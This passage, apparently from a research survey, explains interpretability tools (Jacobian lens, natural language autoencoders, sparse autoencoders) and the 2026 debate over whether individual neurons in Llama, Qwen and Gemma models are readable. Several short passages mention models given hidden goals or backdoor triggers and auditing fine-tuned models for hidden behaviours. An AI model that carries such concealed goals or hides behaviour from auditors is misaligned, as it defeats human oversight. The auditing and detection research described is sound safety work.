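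An autoencoder also works only on the layer it was trained on, so unlike the Jacobian lens, it would not show 21, 42 and 49 appearing one after another. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In a model that researchers had given a hidden goal, the output of an autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the goal, while the output of one for a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

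Viswanath used a natural language autoencoder to examine what the lens leaves out. He split concept vectors into their J-space component and the remainder, and added each to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When he added the remainder, the model produced text denying that it noticed anything, but he reports that the remainder still affected the model and that the autoencoder could read it. This is an informal experiment on one model, though it fits Anthropic's finding that most of an activation lies outside what the lens can show.

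Both methods may miss information that the model uses but can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor trained into it. Neither would reveal that weekdays lie on a circle, because each readout describes a single activation and the circle is a pattern across many. A probe or a sparse autoencoder may do better in such cases. These simpler tools are also less able to add information that isn't in the activation, since they mostly take dot products with fixed directions, whereas the verbalizer is a full language model that can add plausible guesses.

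The computation required also limits which activations people examine. The Jacobian lens needs little more than one extra matrix multiplication per activation, and the reviewer found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to fit a usable version. Jointly training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the autoencoder must generate hundreds of tokens of text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the method to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so users must choose which parts to examine and may pick the wrong ones.

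## Qwen and Llama: the case for reading neurons directly

Dictionaries, lenses and written descriptions all add a step between the reader and the model. Researchers built these tools because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In 2026 several groups studied neurons again, using newer models and better methods, and concluded that the field had given up on them too early.

### Two hundred neurons for one verb

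*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with autoencoder features on a small grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B reads a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers" and must continue it with "like" instead of "likes". The researchers took the difference between the two verbs' scores and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could produce it.

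They also ran the phrase with "manager" in the singular. For each neuron they calculated an attribution, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, but with the difference in its activation between the two phrases in place of the activation itself. They kept the neurons with the largest attributions, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (m − m₀) / (M − m₀)

Here M is the score difference in the full model, m is the difference with only the chosen neurons intact, and m₀ is the difference with every neuron at its average. If M is 4, m₀ is 0.5 and m is 3.65, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, which should remove nearly all of the model's preference.

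About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Llama has 458,752 neurons, and the study counts each one separately at every token, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total. It took about as many autoencoder features to do the same.

Earlier comparisons had favoured features, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices of method. First, researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything. Switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating contributions, which averages the effect over several steps between the two phrases, is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on that input.

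A second task gives some evidence that individual neurons have clear meanings, which the small circuit doesn't show. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. Reading neurons directly also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### A gate and two signs

The neurons in Llama and Qwen are more complicated than GPT-2's. Each has two lists of input weights, g for its gate and u for its "up" part, and its activation is a product:

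a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The neuron then adds a × d to the residual stream, where d is its fixed output vector. Some examples:

| Gate, g · x | Up, u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the activation has the same sign as the up part. The neuron can therefore push strongly along d or in the opposite direction, and these pushes can have unrelated effects on the next word. In the third row the gate is nearly closed. In the last row two negative numbers produce a weak positive activation, so a positive activation doesn't always mean that the gate is open.

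GPT-2's neurons have no gate, and their activations never fall below about −0.17, so researchers lost little by looking only at the highest activations. A gated neuron can also have large negative activations, which a list of the highest ones leaves out.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, makes a much broader claim than Arora and colleagues do. He argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. He is partly criticising his own work. He started the OpenAI project that had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that became the original example of superposition.

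That circuit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A car detector appeared to send its signal into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the signal there for a later layer to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes the new interpretation. The "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they pass their signal to one circuit for cars and another for dogs. The most famous polysemantic neuron, which fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat. Balls and wheels make its activation negative. Researchers had relied on images synthesised to excite these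 neurons, and because the training set was full of cats and dogs, the synthesis tended to add whiskers and fur.

Cammarata also shrank one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader meaning. One responded to curves and rings at angles that ten neurons had previously divided between them. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mixture of unrelated features.

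Curves are a weaker test of the superposition hypothesis than they seem, because they appear in nearly every photograph. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were rarely active, so the hypothesis predicts little sharing for curve features. Features for rare subjects in a language model, such as a particular bridge, would be a harder test.

Cammarata attributes neurons with several meanings to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its earlier ones as training goes on. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

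A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is convincing only if someone has tracked how the neuron changed during training. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. That chain would not be evidence if someone made it up after seeing the finished neuron. Researchers can test it by saving copies of the model during training and checking whether each meaning appears after the one it supposedly grew from. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

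In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron signs, which he calls poles, have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. By his count, the 2023 OpenAI study found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

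The 90 per cent is a share of signs, not of whole neurons. If a neuron's two signs were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job for each sign, and most of those would still have two jobs in total.

The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. The audit can also make a neuron's responses look less related than they are. It listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide.

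### Removing nine tenths of the activations

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

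If the normal loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability, a modest drop given how much was removed. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so those are the activations a description needs to explain.

They had AI agents write the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. A language model that saw only the description then did three things:

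- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the least impressive of the three because a description that is much too broad can still score well against random text.

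The simulation test improves on the correlation score from the GPT-2 study, which ignored the size of the activations and their effect on the model. In this test, the researchers switch the neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, then put in the simulated activations and measure how much of the damage they repair. The 73 per cent is a share of the most that could be repaired. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 10 units, of which at most 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8 units, or 58 per cent of the total damage.

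The third result matters because the model worked only from a description. Token-swapping searches had already beaten the strongest corpus examples for most autoencoder features, but they did so by following the neuron's or feature's activation, without using its meaning. If a model can beat the strongest corpus examples using only a description, the description has probably identified what activates the neuron most. It may still be wrong about weaker activations, a problem that agents don't solve.

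### Colorado and tornadoes

Tigges and colleagues also looked for neurons with more than one role. Each time a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect.

One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Perhaps the shared ending "-ado" connects them, or perhaps the neuron came to respond to tornadoes through reports about Colorado's weather. Examining how the neuron developed during training might show which explanation is right.

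The usual displays could easily miss such a mode. Suppose that 980 of the neuron's 1,000 strong firings are on Colorado and 20 are on tornadoes (these numbers are invented). Ten of these firings picked at random would include no tornadoes about 82 per cent of the time. A detection test with 50 passages that activate the neuron and 50 random ones would contain one tornado passage on average, so the description "Colorado" would still score about 99 per cent. Grouping the firings by connections is more likely to reveal the 20, because neurons related to storms might drive them while neurons related to American places drive the other 980.

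In both modes, the neuron adds a multiple of the same vector d. The vector's direction doesn't show whether the text is about Colorado or a tornado, so both later layers and a person reading the neuron have to use other neurons active on the same token to distinguish the two.

The Colorado example also shows how much of a neuron's range a short description may leave out. By definition, 3 per cent of a neuron's activations are above its 97th percentile, but Colorado makes up far less than 3 per cent of ordinary text. So unless the router sends that expert a very unusual selection of tokens, many of the activations above that level must be on something else, even if the strongest are all on Colorado.

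### One name, two Johns

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap did the study in Anthropic's fellowship programme and used the Jacobian lens to turn output vectors into lists of tokens.

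Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. Judged by these inputs alone, it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron.

An earlier machine-written description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −d. Sorting its examples by highest activation would show only the weak positive activations that occur when the gate is nearly closed.

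A neuron could also mix concepts in its output. If its vector were the sum of a direction for "John" and one for "Tuesday", it would promote both every time it fired, and at least one would usually be noise. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The "John" neuron is near the end of a 32-layer model, where an output vector translates almost directly into words. Neurons in early layers are harder to check this way because the Jacobian lens often gives poor readings there. Shone and Dunlap partly address this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and they report that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

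Shone and Dunlap also looked at how Llama recalls facts, and found that most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which had seemed to rule out reading facts from single neurons. Following one fact may therefore mean reading many neurons, but each can still make sense.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than trained classifiers, which had also beaten autoencoder features. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find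 hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had added.

### Pushing every neuron in turn

A model has a fixed set of neurons, so researchers can catalogue all of them. They can't do this for features, because every new dictionary has a different set. The online atlas *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B and records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

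The push changes the residual stream after the neuron's layer:

h becomes h ± α × r × d/‖d‖

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α starts at 1.25. If the reply is incoherent, the makers try again with a smaller α, down to 0.5. At 1.25, the added vector is longer than the residual stream typically is, and far longer than what one neuron among thousands would normally add. The atlas therefore shows how a neuron's direction can affect Qwen when greatly exaggerated, which may have little to do with the neuron's ordinary role. Random directions of the same length might also produce odd personas, and testing some would show how much the choice of neuron matters.

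The results are fairly repeatable. When the makers reran 580 clear personas under three slightly different computing conditions, 536 reappeared. But a language model assigned all the categories, and no human checked them. A neuron that produces a virus persona with one question might also do something quite different with another.

### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent comes from a single model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar measurement for 23 open models. It measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit each model's rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

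Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token (36 × 21.5/37.9).

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
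|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The test also gets stricter as models grow, because larger models have a lower loss and 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount.

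Even so, nobody can read 4,600 neurons per layer for every token. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token, though they covered only one layer and reconstructed it incompletely. The 200 neurons in the study by Arora and colleagues explain a single choice between two forms of a verb. Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact takes far more neurons, so reading neurons looks most practical for questions about one behaviour at a time.

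inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire had tested. Besides the experts chosen by the router, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same loss.

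### What "clean" and "superposition" mean

The reply's title contradicts Cammarata's, but its measurements mostly don't. In the reply, a model is clean if few of its neurons matter on a given token, while Cammarata's 90 per cent is about how many jobs a neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons on every token even if each had one obvious job, or it could need only ten that are all impossible to describe.

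The researchers who defend neurons don't all count jobs the same way either. Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of one job, Tigges and colleagues count groups of connections, and Shone and Dunlap count concepts in the output. The "John" neuron has one job by its output, but it might have two modes if different neurons drive it when it fires on hacking and when it fires on the Gospels. No experiment can decide which count is correct, though one may be more useful for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model is about to write may care only about "John", while someone looking for signs of hacking needs to know that the neuron also fires on the Gospels.

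The term "superposition" causes similar confusion. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also explains. Showing that neurons are less polysemantic than people thought removes one reason to believe in superposition, but doesn't show that it never occurs in models.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which would probably take too many resources to correct. She also cites work that split a model's weights into components and found fewer working components in the MLP layers than neurons.

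The number of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B supports her distinction. All 458,752 add their vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so if many of the neurons have distinct meanings, those meanings must overlap in the residual stream. Clear neurons would therefore not make the residual stream's own coordinates any easier to read. The dictionaries for Sonnet and many of those for Gemma break down the residual stream, so the evidence for clear neurons doesn't make these dictionaries unnecessary.

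### What further tests could settle

Other disagreements are about facts. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded to a several times broader range of things than neurons did, whereas Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that features were much easier to describe than neurons. Running the same tests on the features and neurons of one current model, including each neuron's positive and negative activations, would help resolve this.

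The router may also be responsible for some of the clarity in Goodfire's model. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, and if those tokens are similar, even an unselective neuron will seem to respond to something specific. inneratom-ai tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups, so much of their apparent clarity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the effect could be smaller because the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity. It also plans to test the 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons itself.

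Broader text could also change the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is valuable for predicting what a model will do in new situations, so Goodfire's choice of texts matters a great deal. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning between Wikipedia and a collection of novels, which are much more alike than a news story about Colorado and a jailbreak.
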